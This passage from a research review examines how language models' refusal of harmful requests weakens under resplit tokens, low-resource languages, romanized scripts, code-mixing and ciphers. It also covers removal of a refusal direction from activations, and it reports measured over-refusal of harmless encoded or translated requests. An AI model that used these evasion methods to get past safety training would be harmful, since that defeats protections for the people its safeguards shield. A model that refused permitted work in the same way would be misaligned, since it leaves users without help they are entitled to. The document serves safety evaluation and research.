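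Steger and colleagues found two weaknesses in how StochasTok chooses splits. It can't reach some tokenizations. To turn "revolution" into "re + vol + ution" in two steps, it would first have to create "revol" or "volution", and neither is in the vocabulary. It also favours some splits over others. Suppose it has divided a token into two parts, and the first can be split further in one way and the second in four. It picks each part half the time, so the first part's only split has a probability of 1/2, while each of the second part's four splits has a probability of 1/8.

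Their two alternatives avoid this. One sets how many times to split each token, as StochasTok would, then picks among all the ways to do so with equal probability. The other fixes the total number of splits and picks with equal probability among all tokenizations of the text with that many splits. It can do this without listing them all, by picking each token with probability proportional to the number of ways to complete the text after it, which a count like *N(i)* provides.

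After ordinary fine-tuning on questions about letters and words, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy fell by 29.8 points, from 94.0% to 64.2%, when the text was split into tokens completely at random. The table shows the change in accuracy after fine-tuning with varied splits.

| Method | 0.1 splits per token | 0.5 splits per token | 1 split per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| StochasTok | −11.7 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
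| Even choice within each token | −8.8 | −0.1 | +1.4 |
| Even choice over the whole text | −4.8 | −0.6 | +2.8 |

With at least one split for every two tokens, all three methods nearly eliminated the loss, and accuracy on canonical text stayed about the same.

Random splits are an easier test than splits chosen to cause errors. When Steger and colleagues searched for splits that favoured a wrong answer, the accuracy of the model with ordinary fine-tuning fell from 94% to 6.1%, far below guessing. The model trained on splits of the whole text, chosen with equal probability, fell only to 69.6%, but it still lost about 25 points even though random splits had barely affected it. A further experiment suggests that the range of splits in training matters more than choosing among them evenly. Adding tokenizations that StochasTok couldn't produce made the model more robust, while evening out the probabilities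 of those it could produce made no significant difference.

### Costs and limits

Pretraining on varied splits makes a model worse at predicting canonical text. Steger and colleagues pretrained a 50-million-parameter model with one split for every two tokens. Its perplexity on canonical text, roughly the number of next tokens that remain plausible at each step, was 53, compared with 30 for a model trained normally. On text split at the same rate as its training data, the new model's perplexity was 30 and the normal model's was 475. The new model does worse on canonical text because it also has to predict unusual tokens. Fine-tuning can avoid this by varying only how the request is split and keeping the answer canonical.

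Fine-tuning alone may not be enough when data are scarce. In *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization*, Visser, Grobler and Dunaiski (2026) trained small models in six languages, including Kiswahili and isiXhosa. BPE-dropout usually worked best when used in both pretraining and fine-tuning. When used only in fine-tuning, it sometimes did worse than no dropout if there was little fine-tuning data, perhaps because the model had never seen such splits. The disadvantage shrank with more data. These models are much smaller than modern chat models, but the result matters for safety training, which often uses little data and comes after pretraining with canonical splits.

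Training on varied splits in one language can help in others. Ghosh and Jyothi fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 1,116 English science questions and tested it in all the languages in their study. One version was trained on 30 copies of each question, all with the canonical split. Another was trained on 30 copies with splits ranging from the canonical one to single characters.

| Fine-tuning in English | Accuracy, canonical | Accuracy, random split | Relative drop |
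|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 8.5% |
| 30 canonical copies | 81.2% | 73.7% | 9.4% |
| 30 varied copies | 81.8% | 74.8% | 8.6% |

Training on varied copies raised accuracy on random splits by 3.0 points, but training on repeated canonical copies also raised it by 1.9 points. The relative drop in accuracy on random splits was almost the same as before fine-tuning. English-only training therefore made the model better at the task in other languages, with a small extra benefit from varied splits, but did little to reduce its sensitivity to how the text was split.

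Steger and colleagues got a far larger effect, possibly because their learning rate was 40 times higher, which could have let training change the model more. Another possible reason is that they trained and tested on the same kinds of question in English, while Ghosh and Jyothi tested whether the benefit carried over to other languages.

### Whether it protects refusal

Steger and colleagues recommend varied splits for fine-tuning in general, but all these training studies measured accuracy on tasks such as translation and question answering. No one seems to have published a test of whether such training also protects a model's refusal of harmful requests.

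There is some reason to expect that it would. After fine-tuning with varied splits, Steger and colleagues' model produced more similar activations for different splits of the same word, especially in the deeper layers. That similarity should help refusal carry over from canonical requests to resplit ones. But the training could also help the model understand resplit requests without making it more likely to refuse the harmful ones, and its answers to those would become more useful.

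Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same safety data, one with requests split into their canonical tokens and one with requests split in varied ways, while keeping the canonical split for answers in both. They could compare how often each copy refuses harmful and harmless requests under canonical and random splits. They would also need to test the splits that weaken refusal most, because good results on random splits do not rule out a large drop in refusals on the worst ones.

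## Low-resource languages and unusual scripts

A request in Swahili or Khmer normally reaches a model in its canonical tokens, but the safety data may contain few or no refusals in that language. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies. It reports that in 2023 Yong and colleagues got past GPT-4's refusals as much as 79% of the time by translating harmful requests into low-resource languages, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. Deng and colleagues found soon afterwards that harmful content was about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

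### Refusal in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues grouped languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a rough guide to how much of each went into pretraining. They tested ten high-resource languages, including English, Chinese and Polish, and seven medium-resource ones, including Arabic, Hindi and Thai. The six low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. They gave three open models the same 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each language, machine-translated from English, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge which responses were refusals.

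| Share of Common Crawl | Harmful: Qwen2.5 7B | Harmful: Gemma 2 9B | Harmful: Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful: mean | Harmless: mean | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (over 1%) | 85.6% | 94.5% | 83.5% | 87.9% | 1.0% | 87 |
| Medium (0.1–1%) | 74.4% | 92.5% | 69.8% | 78.9% | 1.7% | 77 |
| Low (under 0.1%) | 28.8% | 70.3% | 32.5% | 43.9% | 9.8% | 34 |

The last column gives refusal selectivity, the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on harmless ones:

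$$\Delta = R_{\text{harmful}} - R_{\text{harmless}}$$

A perfect model scores 100 points. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and so does one that answers everything.

Languages can rank differently by selectivity than by how often a model refuses harmful requests. Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests in Yoruba, its highest rate in any of the six low-resource languages, but it also refused 39.8% of harmless ones. Its selectivity, the difference between these rates, was 3.7 percentage points in Yoruba and 29.8 in Sinhala, where it refused slightly fewer harmful requests. In Amharic it refused harmless requests slightly more often than harmful ones.

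The gap also depends on the model. Gemma refused 86.2% of harmful requests in Swahili, about as many as Qwen did in Dutch.

### Lower scores or a weaker signal

Aziz and colleagues tested whether the models failed to detect harm or detected it without refusing. They computed a single harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages combined and scored requests in the other 13 languages along it. They then calculated the AUC, the chance that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages. Even the weakest results in low-resource languages were far above 0.5, and some of the high values came from languages in which the model rarely refused.

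In all three models, though, the average harmful request scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so fewer requests reached the range where the model refuses.

Removing this direction stops most refusals in high-resource languages. The effect was greatest in the middle of the network, at layer 15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma and 10 in Llama. In Qwen and Gemma, removing this direction stopped more refusals than removing one computed from English alone.

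The opposite test added the direction *v* to the activations *h* with increasing strength λ:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

In Qwen, this restored many refusals in low-resource languages, but reaching the peak refusal rate took a larger λ than in high-resource languages. That fits the diagnosis, since a request that starts further below the threshold needs a larger λ to cross it.

Lower scores don't explain every failure, and at least for Qwen, something besides the threshold must be wrong. Aziz and colleagues also tried a repair that adds the direction whenever a small classifier labels a request harmful. In Amharic, the classifier correctly labelled 83.6% of the harmful requests to Qwen, but for 52.1% of all harmful requests, Qwen didn't refuse even though the direction had been added. Across the six languages, such cases made up 68% of Qwen's remaining failures, 50% of Llama's and 6% of Gemma's.

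The AUC may also overstate how well the models recognise harm. The harmful requests come from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, so the two groups probably differ in topic and phrasing as well as harmfulness. Harmless requests about dangerous-sounding subjects would be a harder test.

The main rival explanation is that models separate harmful from harmless requests poorly outside English. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, based this view partly on the silhouette score. For each request, let *a* be the average distance between its activations and those of other requests of the same kind, and *b* the average distance to requests of the other kind. The score is the average over all requests of

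$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and runs from −1 to 1, with higher values for more distinct groups. The table shows their results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Language | Silhouette score | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.496 | 1.9% |
| Yoruba | 0.317 | 82.9% |
| Thai | 0.241 | 10.0% |
| Chinese | 0.227 | 11.9% |
| German | 0.218 | 3.5% |

In Llama, English has the best separation, Yoruba comes second, and German, where the model nearly always refused, comes last. Yoruba is also second in Qwen2.5 7B and has the lowest score only in Gemma 2 9B. Weak separation by this measure therefore can't explain why Llama and Qwen refuse in German but not in Yoruba.

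The silhouette score and the AUC can disagree because the silhouette score uses every dimension of the activations. Suppose two harmful requests have activations (1, 5) and (1, −5), and two harmless ones have (0, 5) and (0, −5). The first number separates the groups perfectly, so the AUC along it is 1. But each request is closer on average to the other group than to the other request in its own group, so the silhouette score is −0.45. If the second number reflects the topic, varied topics alone can produce a poor silhouette score.

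Wang and colleagues also observed that the harmful requests a model answered lay between the harmful requests it refused and the harmless requests. A drop in harmfulness scores would produce the same pattern.

### How universal is the refusal direction?

Wang and colleagues also found that removing a refusal direction computed from English made models answer far more harmful requests in all 14 languages they tested. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, usually raising the share of harmful requests answered to around 90% or more. Adding a direction brought that share close to zero in most languages, but in Yoruba, adding the English direction to Gemma 2 lowered it only from 58% to 28%.

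The models already refused fairly reliably in all four source languages. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The first three percentage columns show the percentage of harmful requests the model answered.

| Language | Unmodified | English direction removed | English direction added | Silhouette score |
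|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 99.8% | – | 0.356 |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 1% | 0.169 |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | – | – | 0.085 |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 41% | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 43% | 0.065 |

The rates for Bashkir and Tajik had little room to rise, so Ivanova calculated how much of that room each removal used up. If *c* is the share of harmful requests answered, the effect is

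$$E = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

By this measure, the English direction had a large effect in both Bashkir (0.81) and Tajik (0.89). The Belarusian direction also affected refusal in every language, though only weakly in Bashkir.

Directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik did much worse. Removing the Bashkir direction even reduced the share of harmful requests the model answered in Bashkir, from 88% to 72%. Ivanova concludes that neither direction reliably changes refusal in any language. That conclusion seems too strong for Tajik, because removing its direction raised the share answered in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, an effect of 0.63.

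The method may be partly responsible for these weak directions. Wang and colleagues' procedure first drops harmful requests that the model is unlikely to refuse, which could leave few examples in Bashkir or Tajik. It also compares languages at a single layer. At layer 30, which works best for English, the Bashkir direction is almost at right angles to the English one, but the two align better around layers 35 to 40. Tajik aligns best with English around layers 20 to 25. The model may therefore represent harm in these languages at different depths than in English.

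Ivanova's silhouette scores are lowest in the two languages where the model refused least, which supports the weak-separation view better than Wang and colleagues' figures do. Both diagnoses could still be right, because Aziz and colleagues didn't test Bashkir or Tajik. Models may recognise harm but underrate it in languages they handle moderately well, and recognise it poorly in languages they can barely handle. Calculating the AUC for Bashkir and Tajik along the English direction would be a simple check.

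### Script or language

Ivanova's requests use Cyrillic in all three languages, so script alone can't explain a range from 24.7% to 92.0%. The number of speakers doesn't explain it either, because Tajik has more native speakers than Belarusian (8.4 million versus 5.1 million). But Belarusian has more digital text and tools, and its close relationship to Russian probably helps the model.

The results of Aziz and colleagues support the same conclusion. All seven of their medium-resource languages use non-Latin scripts, yet the models refused 78.9% of harmful requests in them. In Swahili and Yoruba, low-resource languages that use the Latin alphabet, the models refused only 49% and 44%. The average for the four low-resource languages with other scripts was not much lower, at 43%.

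A language's script may still matter when it differs from that of a better-known relative. Tajik is largely mutually intelligible with Persian, but Persian uses the Arabic script. Qwen2.5 7B refused 67% of harmful requests in Persian, while the larger Qwen2.5 14B refused only about 8% in Tajik. These figures come from two studies that used different judges, so the exact difference is uncertain, but what the model learned from Persian text evidently did little to make it refuse harmful requests in Tajik.

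Comparing requests in the same language but different scripts is a cleaner test. *BanglaShield* (2026) asked six models to rate the severity of unsafe requests in Bangla. The models labelled 47.0% of the requests safe in Bangla script and 63.4% safe in Latin letters. Command A+ did worst on the romanized requests, labelling 87.8% of them safe. These figures measure whether models recognise harm when asked to classify it, which may not match how often they refuse.

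The effect also appears outside safety. *Script Gap* (2025) gave five models the same health messages in native and Latin script and found that their weighted F1 scores were 5.4 points lower on average for the Latin version. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score was about 3 points lower.

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) suggests a reason. In two small models, the internal units associated with a language overlapped little between text in its native script and romanized text, usually by less than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The romanized text didn't resemble English inside the models either.

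Romanized Bangla uses the same letters as English, the language with the most safety data, yet the models recognised harm in it less often. Recognition seems to depend on how much text a model has seen in that combination of language and script. Many people also mix languages within a sentence. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which mixed-language requests got past refusals 67% of the time in GPT-3.5 and 40% in GPT-4.

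### How much token fragmentation explains

Tokenizers usually split words in rare languages into more tokens. The average number of tokens per word is called fertility. Lemofouet and colleagues list this fragmentation among the reasons safety training transfers poorly.

Fragmentation can come from a lack of text or from the script. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) found that Bashkir takes between 2.92 and 7.80 tokens per word, depending on the model, while English takes 1.26 to 1.37. Turkish, which builds words in a similar way, varied little across models, and every model's vocabulary includes Cyrillic letters. The paper therefore attributes the fragmentation to the shortage of Bashkir text.

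*Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026) describes a fault in some of the rules that tokenizers use to split text into words. These rules don't count vowel signs as letters, so they cut inside words in scripts such as Devanagari, used for Hindi, where vowel signs attach to consonants. More training text can't fix this, because the tokenizer never merges text across a cut. Latin, Cyrillic, Korean and Chinese text is unaffected.

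Fragmented languages usually also have less training data, which makes it harder to show that fragmentation causes worse behaviour. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared accuracy with fertility (tokens per word) for ten models in five subjects. Higher fertility went with lower accuracy in all 50 comparisons, but only 12 remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Scarce training data could account for part of the pattern, according to the paper.

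*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) tried to separate the effects of token fragmentation and scarce training data across 30 languages. It measured a direction in the activations associated with the model's usual assistant character. In languages with higher fertility (more tokens per word), this direction was shorter (correlation −0.755) and less similar to its English counterpart (−0.875). After the analysis controlled for each language's share of Common Crawl, fertility no longer predicted the direction's length but still predicted its similarity to English. The share of Common Crawl predicted both.

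In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for fragmentation, though for a different behaviour, sycophancy, which is a tendency to agree with the user whether or not the user is right. Across 38 languages, they compared the probabilities that six models gave to an agreeing reply and to a refusal or neutral disagreement. Mistral 7B preferred to agree in 28.0% of cases in high-resource languages and 57.2% in the five with the least data. The increase was nearly the same for neutral topics and for safety-critical ones such as illegal activities.

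In general-purpose models such as Mistral and Qwen, sycophancy rose with fertility. Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, which have more efficient tokenizers for Indian languages, were about as sycophantic in the low-resource group as in the high-resource group. Shah and colleagues call this causal evidence, but both models also had more training aimed at those languages, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of the training data.

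They also report that language family and script improve predictions of sycophancy. However, their 38 languages use 18 scripts, 13 of which appear in only one language each. If the analysis gives every script its own term, it will fit those 13 languages perfectly, whatever the cause of their sycophancy.

*IndicSafe* (2026) argues against a role for script coverage. It found no unknown tokens when it ran requests in 12 South Asian languages through two multilingual tokenizers. That shows only that the tokenizers could represent the text, and the chat models whose refusal rates it reports use neither of them. Refusal was often higher in lower-resource languages, though, which is still a useful counterexample. Mistral 7B, for instance, refused 61.6% of requests in Punjabi. There is no separate rate for harmless requests, so this could be over-refusal, as with Qwen in Yoruba.

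None of these results shows how fragmentation affects refusal when the amount of training data stays the same. To measure this effect, researchers could train two models on identical text with different tokenizers, give them the same safety training, and compare their selectivity in the languages that the tokenizers split differently.

### Commercial models and comprehension

The studies by Aziz, Wang and Ivanova used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) also tested larger open models and four commercial ones from 2025: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1. Each harmful request came with the address of a web page containing material that directly assisted the task. The model first decided whether to fetch the page and then wrote an answer. The language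 of the request varied, but the page was always in English.

| Language of request | Fetched: open, 3–14B | Fetched: open, 27–31B | Fetched: commercial | Harmful answer: open, 3–14B | Harmful answer: open, 27–31B | Harmful answer: commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61.7% | 33.1% | 39.1% | 64.3% | 56.0% | 46.5% |
| Chinese, Hindi | 75.6% | 41.0% | 43.7% | 58.4% | 64.2% | 67.2% |
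| Low-resource | 92.1% | 39.9% | 70.9% | 52.7% | 62.8% | 60.7% |

The percentages for harmful answers include only requests for which the model fetched the page. The low-resource languages were Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

The commercial models fetched about 95% of pages for harmless requests in both English and Igbo, but the rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. The gap between harmless and harmful requests therefore shrank from about 56 points to 22. Script again seems secondary, since the rate for harmful requests was 79% in Haitian Creole, which uses Latin letters, and 43% in Hindi, which uses Devanagari.

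After fetching a page, the small models gave fewer harmful answers in low-resource languages than in English, while the commercial models gave more. Differences in comprehension explain much of this contrast. The small models correctly summarised the aim of a harmful request 99.2% of the time in English but only 10.0% to 48.4% of the time in the four low-resource languages. The larger and commercial models did so 60.1% to 94.7% of the time. Nawal and colleagues excluded copyright cases and found that, for requests the small models had understood, the share of harmful answers was similar in English (67.9%) and the low-resource languages (71.0%). For requests they hadn't understood, the share was 63.8% in English and 53.7% in the low-resource languages.

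An automated check of the harmless answers gave similar results. In English, 70.1% of the small models' harmless answers were real refusals, but in Lao only 23.3% were, and most of the rest were unusable. Refusals made up 65.6% to 92.2% of the commercial models' harmless answers, depending on the language.

In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash without any web pages. The model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. Faruna wrote the requests in each African language directly, which avoids the flaws of machine translation.

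Other features of the test may have widened the gap. The English requests were blunt, while the others presented the same aims as history, folklore or fiction, so framing changed along with language. The scoring program searched for English refusal phrases and counted very short answers as refusals, so it would have missed a longer refusal in Yoruba.

There were also only 14 requests per language. Five refusals out of 14, roughly the result for Igala, have a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 61%, so the order of the four languages is uncertain. Faruna defines the loss of refusal as

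$$1 - \frac{R_{L}}{R_{\text{English}}}$$

where the numerator is the refusal rate in the other language. The published loss of 0.55 for Igala is instead the plain difference between 90% and 35%. The formula gives 0.61.

### Translation and judging

Poor translation could make a harmful request look harmless or meaningless. To check for this, Aziz and colleagues translated their requests back into English and scored how close the meaning was to the original, from 0 to 100. Harmful requests scored 94.5 in Sinhala and 93.2 in Japanese, yet the models refused 50% of them in Sinhala and 76% in Japanese. Loss of meaning evidently doesn't explain that difference, although a translation can keep its meaning and still sound unnatural.

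Nawal and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the Igbo requests that had passed their strictest translation check. Across all ten models, fetching was 23.3 points higher than for English, compared with 27.5 points higher for the full set. Ivanova reviewed every translation by hand, but relied on knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, and was least confident about the Bashkir ones.

Refusal rates can also be low when speakers of the language have written or edited the requests. On IndoSafety, a benchmark in formal and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages, the models Aziz and colleagues tested refused 6% to 16% of harmful requests. But many of these requests concern misinformation, privacy or local sensitivities, and models may refuse such requests less often in any language.

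The choice of judge can affect the measured refusal rate as much as the language does. Wang and colleagues translated answers into English and judged them with WildGuard, a moderation model, while Aziz and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Both studies included three of the same models and many of the same requests. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each team counted as not refused.

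| Model and language | Wang and colleagues | Aziz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, English | 1.9% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Japanese | 25.0% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Yoruba | 82.9% | 79.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Yoruba | 74.0% | 56.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Yoruba | 56.6% | 33.4% |

Some of the disagreement between the studies may come from how they generated answers, not just from their judges. Still, in every model the gap between English and Yoruba is far larger than this disagreement, while a difference of 10 or 20 points between two languages could easily depend on the study.

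People checked 600 of GPT-4o-mini's labels from low-resource languages and agreed with 92.5% of them. The model correctly identified 114 of 127 refusals and mislabeled 32 of 473 other answers as refusals. If it makes these errors equally often for harmful and harmless requests, the true refusal rates in low-resource languages are about 45% for harmful requests and 4% for harmless ones, compared with measured rates of 43.9% and 9.8%. Selectivity would then be about 41 points, still less than half its value in high-resource languages.

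A model can comply with a harmful request without giving a harmful answer. In Ivanova's test, the unmodified model complied with about 24% of harmful requests in Belarusian, but only 16% counted as successful attacks.

Translated tests also miss harms that don't arise in English. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. A benchmark made by translating English requests is unlikely to include questions about those products.

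## Code, ciphers and other encoded text

A harmful request written as a program or in a cipher can be unlike the examples used in safety training even if it contains no rare tokens. Code is common in pretraining text, and the tokenizer usually splits enciphered words into short, common tokens.

Encodings can change how text splits into tokens. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested an encoding that replaces some letters with look-alikes from another alphabet. The encoded text needed about four times as many tokens per character as plain text.

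A cipher has exactly one correct decoding, as *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) points out, so researchers can check precisely whether a model has read a message. This helps them test a three-step account of safety gaps, in which a weak model can't read a format, a stronger one can read it but hasn't learned to refuse harmful requests written in it, and later training closes the gap.

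### SORRY-Bench

*SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) contains 440 unsafe requests, ten on each of 44 topics ranging from fraud to unqualified legal advice. The researchers rewrote every request in 20 ways, using six writing styles, five persuasion techniques, four encodings and five languages other than English. They tested 56 models on the original requests and eight of those models on the rewritten ones. Their judge, a small Mistral model fine-tuned on human labels, counted an answer as compliance only if it gave substantial help, so nonsense counted as refusal.

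Technical wording raised compliance in all eight models, by 8 to 19 points. Persuasion raised it in 39 of the 40 combinations of model and technique, sometimes by more than 60 points. Phrasing the request as a question lowered it slightly in most models. The table shows compliance rates for plain English, three Indian languages (Tamil, Malayalam and Marathi) and the encodings. The ranges give the lowest and highest rates in each group.

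| Model | Plain English | Indian languages | Encodings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 67% | 9–39% | 0–2% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 68% | 15–44% | 0–1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 35% | 8–15% | 1–5% |
| Gemma 7B | 18% | 73–78% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22% | 49–60% | 0–2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% | 57–69% | 0–3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16% | 36–38% | 0–2% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 26–31% | 0–46% |

The results for the Indian languages fit all three steps of the account. Mistral, OpenChat and Vicuna handled these languages poorly and complied less than in English. Gemma, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 handled them better and complied far more. GPT-4o complied about as often as in English. The results for the encodings show only the first two steps. Seven models almost never complied, while GPT-4o complied with 42% and 46% of requests in two of the encodings and with 10% and 0% in the others. But these models come from several developers with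 different safety training, so their order in the table doesn't show how any one model changed over time.

SORRY-Bench also doesn't measure how many encoded requests a model could read. If unread requests never count as compliance, the compliance rate is

$$C = r\,a$$

where *r* is the share of requests the model can read and *a* is the share of those it complies with. Llama 3 70B complied with at most 3% of requests in any encoding. If *a* stayed at its plain-English value of 35%, the model read only about 9% of them. But it could also have read them all and declined 97%. GPT-4o's 46% is easier to interpret. Since *r* can't exceed 1, GPT-4o must have complied with at least 46% of the requests it read in that encoding, compared with 30% in plain English.

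*PsychoSafe* (2026), which trains models to give psychologically informed refusals, reran the benchmark on a Qwen3.5 model. Before that training, the model complied with 0.5%, 4.7%, 10.4% and 16.4% of requests in the four encodings, compared with 34.7% in Tamil and 29.5% in Malayalam. *PsychoSafe* attributes the low rates for encodings to unreliable decoding. That is plausible for the lowest rate but less so for the highest, because the model complied with somewhere between 16% and 22% of plain requests. Unless it complied more readily with encoded requests than with plain ones, it must have decoded at least three quarters of the requests in the encoding with the 16.4% rate.

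### Measuring reading and refusal together

Zhang and colleagues directly measured how well models read encoded text. They gave 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics to four open models from 2024, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They also asked each model to decode the encoded text and restate it.

Only two of seven encodings gave usable results on more than one model. One was the look-alike letters, which all four models read correctly 88% to 98% of the time. The other used Unicode characters styled like bold type, which three models read perfectly and Mistral couldn't read at all. With the other five, either no model could read the text or too many answers just repeated it. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, then the percentage of harmless requests refused.

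| Model | Plain text | Look-alike letters | Styled letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 / 10 | 99 / 99 | 59 / 41 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 / 11 | 91 / 30 | 86 / 9 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 / 16 | 93 / 48 | 44 / 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 / 1 | 91 / 63 | 100 / 100 |

Tülu 3 shows the predicted gap most clearly. It read the styled letters perfectly but refused only 44% of harmful requests written in them, compared with 95% in plain text. Mistral's refusal rate was 100%, but only because it couldn't read the requests and the judge counted irrelevant or repeated text as refusal. Zhang and colleagues report only refusals, not how much harmful help Tülu gave, because their automated judge of harmful compliance also flagged 61% to 70% of answers to harmless plain requests.

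Look-alike letters caused the opposite problem, too many refusals. All four models could read the letters, but they refused at least 91% of harmful requests and between 30% and 99% of harmless ones. Llama's refusal selectivity fell from 82 points to zero. A model that can read a format before it has learned to refuse in it may therefore refuse almost everything in that format instead of complying.

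The encoding itself caused only part of the problem. Each encoded request came with a sentence announcing the encoding. When Zhang and colleagues added that sentence to unencoded requests, Llama refused 83% of the harmless ones, up from 10%, perhaps because its safety training had led it to treat any mention of an encoding as a warning sign. The sentence barely affected Qwen, whose selectivity was 82 points in plain text, 80 with the announcement, and 55 when the text was encoded too.

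Few earlier studies could have detected this over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues checked eleven earlier papers on transformed requests and found only one that reported how often models rejected harmless requests transformed in the same way. In that paper, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b treated up to 40% of harmless requests in one encoding as unsafe.

### Whether later training closes the gap

Tülu 3's developers released the model after each stage of its training, which let Zhang and colleagues follow a single model through training. The stages are supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

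| | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text: harmful / harmless refused | 100 / 45 | 96 / 17 | 96 / 16 |
| Look-alike letters: harmful / harmless refused | 99 / 79 | 90 / 61 | 94 / 48 |
| Selectivity, plain text | 55 | 79 | 80 |
| Selectivity, look-alike letters | 20 | 29 | 46 |

Selectivity on encoded requests rose by 26 points (95% confidence interval 14 to 38), entirely because of fewer refusals of harmless requests. Tülu's training data include harmless requests chosen to reduce over-refusal, and this evidently reduced over-refusal of encoded requests too.

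Zhang and colleagues conclude that later training didn't narrow the gap between plain and encoded text, because selectivity was 35 points lower for encoded text at the start and 34 points lower at the end. That conclusion depends on measuring the gap in points, because selectivity for encoded text rose from 36% to 58% of selectivity for plain text.

This experiment can't show whether later training restores missing refusals, because Tülu already refused 99% of harmful requests in this encoding after the first stage. Styled letters would be a better test, since the finished model refused few harmful requests written in them. Researchers could test all three versions of Tülu on styled letters and measure how well each version reads them.

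Reasoning models might handle encoded requests better because they can decode a message before deciding how to respond. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the safety training behind its o-series models, which teaches them the text of the safety rules instead of having them infer the rules from examples. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without safety data. It then adds the relevant rules to the model's instructions, collects its reasoning and answers to safety-related requests, and removes the added rules from these examples. Fine-tuning on the examples teaches the model to recall the rules without being shown them. OpenAI then applies reinforcement learning, using a reward model that is given the rules.

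In an example from OpenAI, a user sends o1 a harmful request in a simple cipher. In its written reasoning, o1 decodes the request, recognises an attempt to avoid the police, compares it with the rules and refuses. Writing out the decoded message probably helps because it puts the request into the model's context in plain English, the form used in most of its refusal training.

OpenAI also tested whether safety training on plain English carried over to encoded and non-English requests. It reports strong generalization to situations outside the training data, but its announcement gives no rates for this test. In the same announcement, o1 refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than GPT-4o. But the harmless requests came from XSTest, a benchmark that, according to Zhang and colleagues, contains no mention of encodings or ciphers, so the improvement doesn't show that o1 answers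 harmless encoded requests.

Outside researchers are more cautious about o1. *Don't Command, Cultivate* (2024) found that the model didn't reason about safety for every request, and that this was a bigger problem when the request was encoded as mathematics. A model that skips this reasoning loses the main advantage of deliberative alignment. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes the unsafe behaviour that remains after such training to the base model.

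### What system cards report

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, offer limited evidence on whether models refuse encoded requests. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores disallowed content by type of harm, such as violence or extremism, and finds the model on par with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Scores by topic don't show whether a model still refuses a request on the same topic written in a cipher. OpenAI also estimates how often disallowed content appears in a sample resembling real user traffic, but encoded requests are probably too rare there to affect the estimate.

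On the card, GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 for hateful content, which OpenAI found was caused by requests to translate hateful text. Its policies allow those translations. Decoding a hateful message could similarly produce text that looks like a violation even though the request is legitimate. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* therefore evaluates separately whether a model refuses harmful instructions and whether it generates unsafe text in response to harmless ones.

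Refusal rates may also become less informative for newer models. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI describes moving from refusal training to safe-completion training, which judges a model by the safety of its output. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 is safer than the refusal-trained o3, especially on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. A model trained for safe completions could give a safe partial answer to an encoded request, which a count of refusals would miss.

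### Harmful programs and requests written as code

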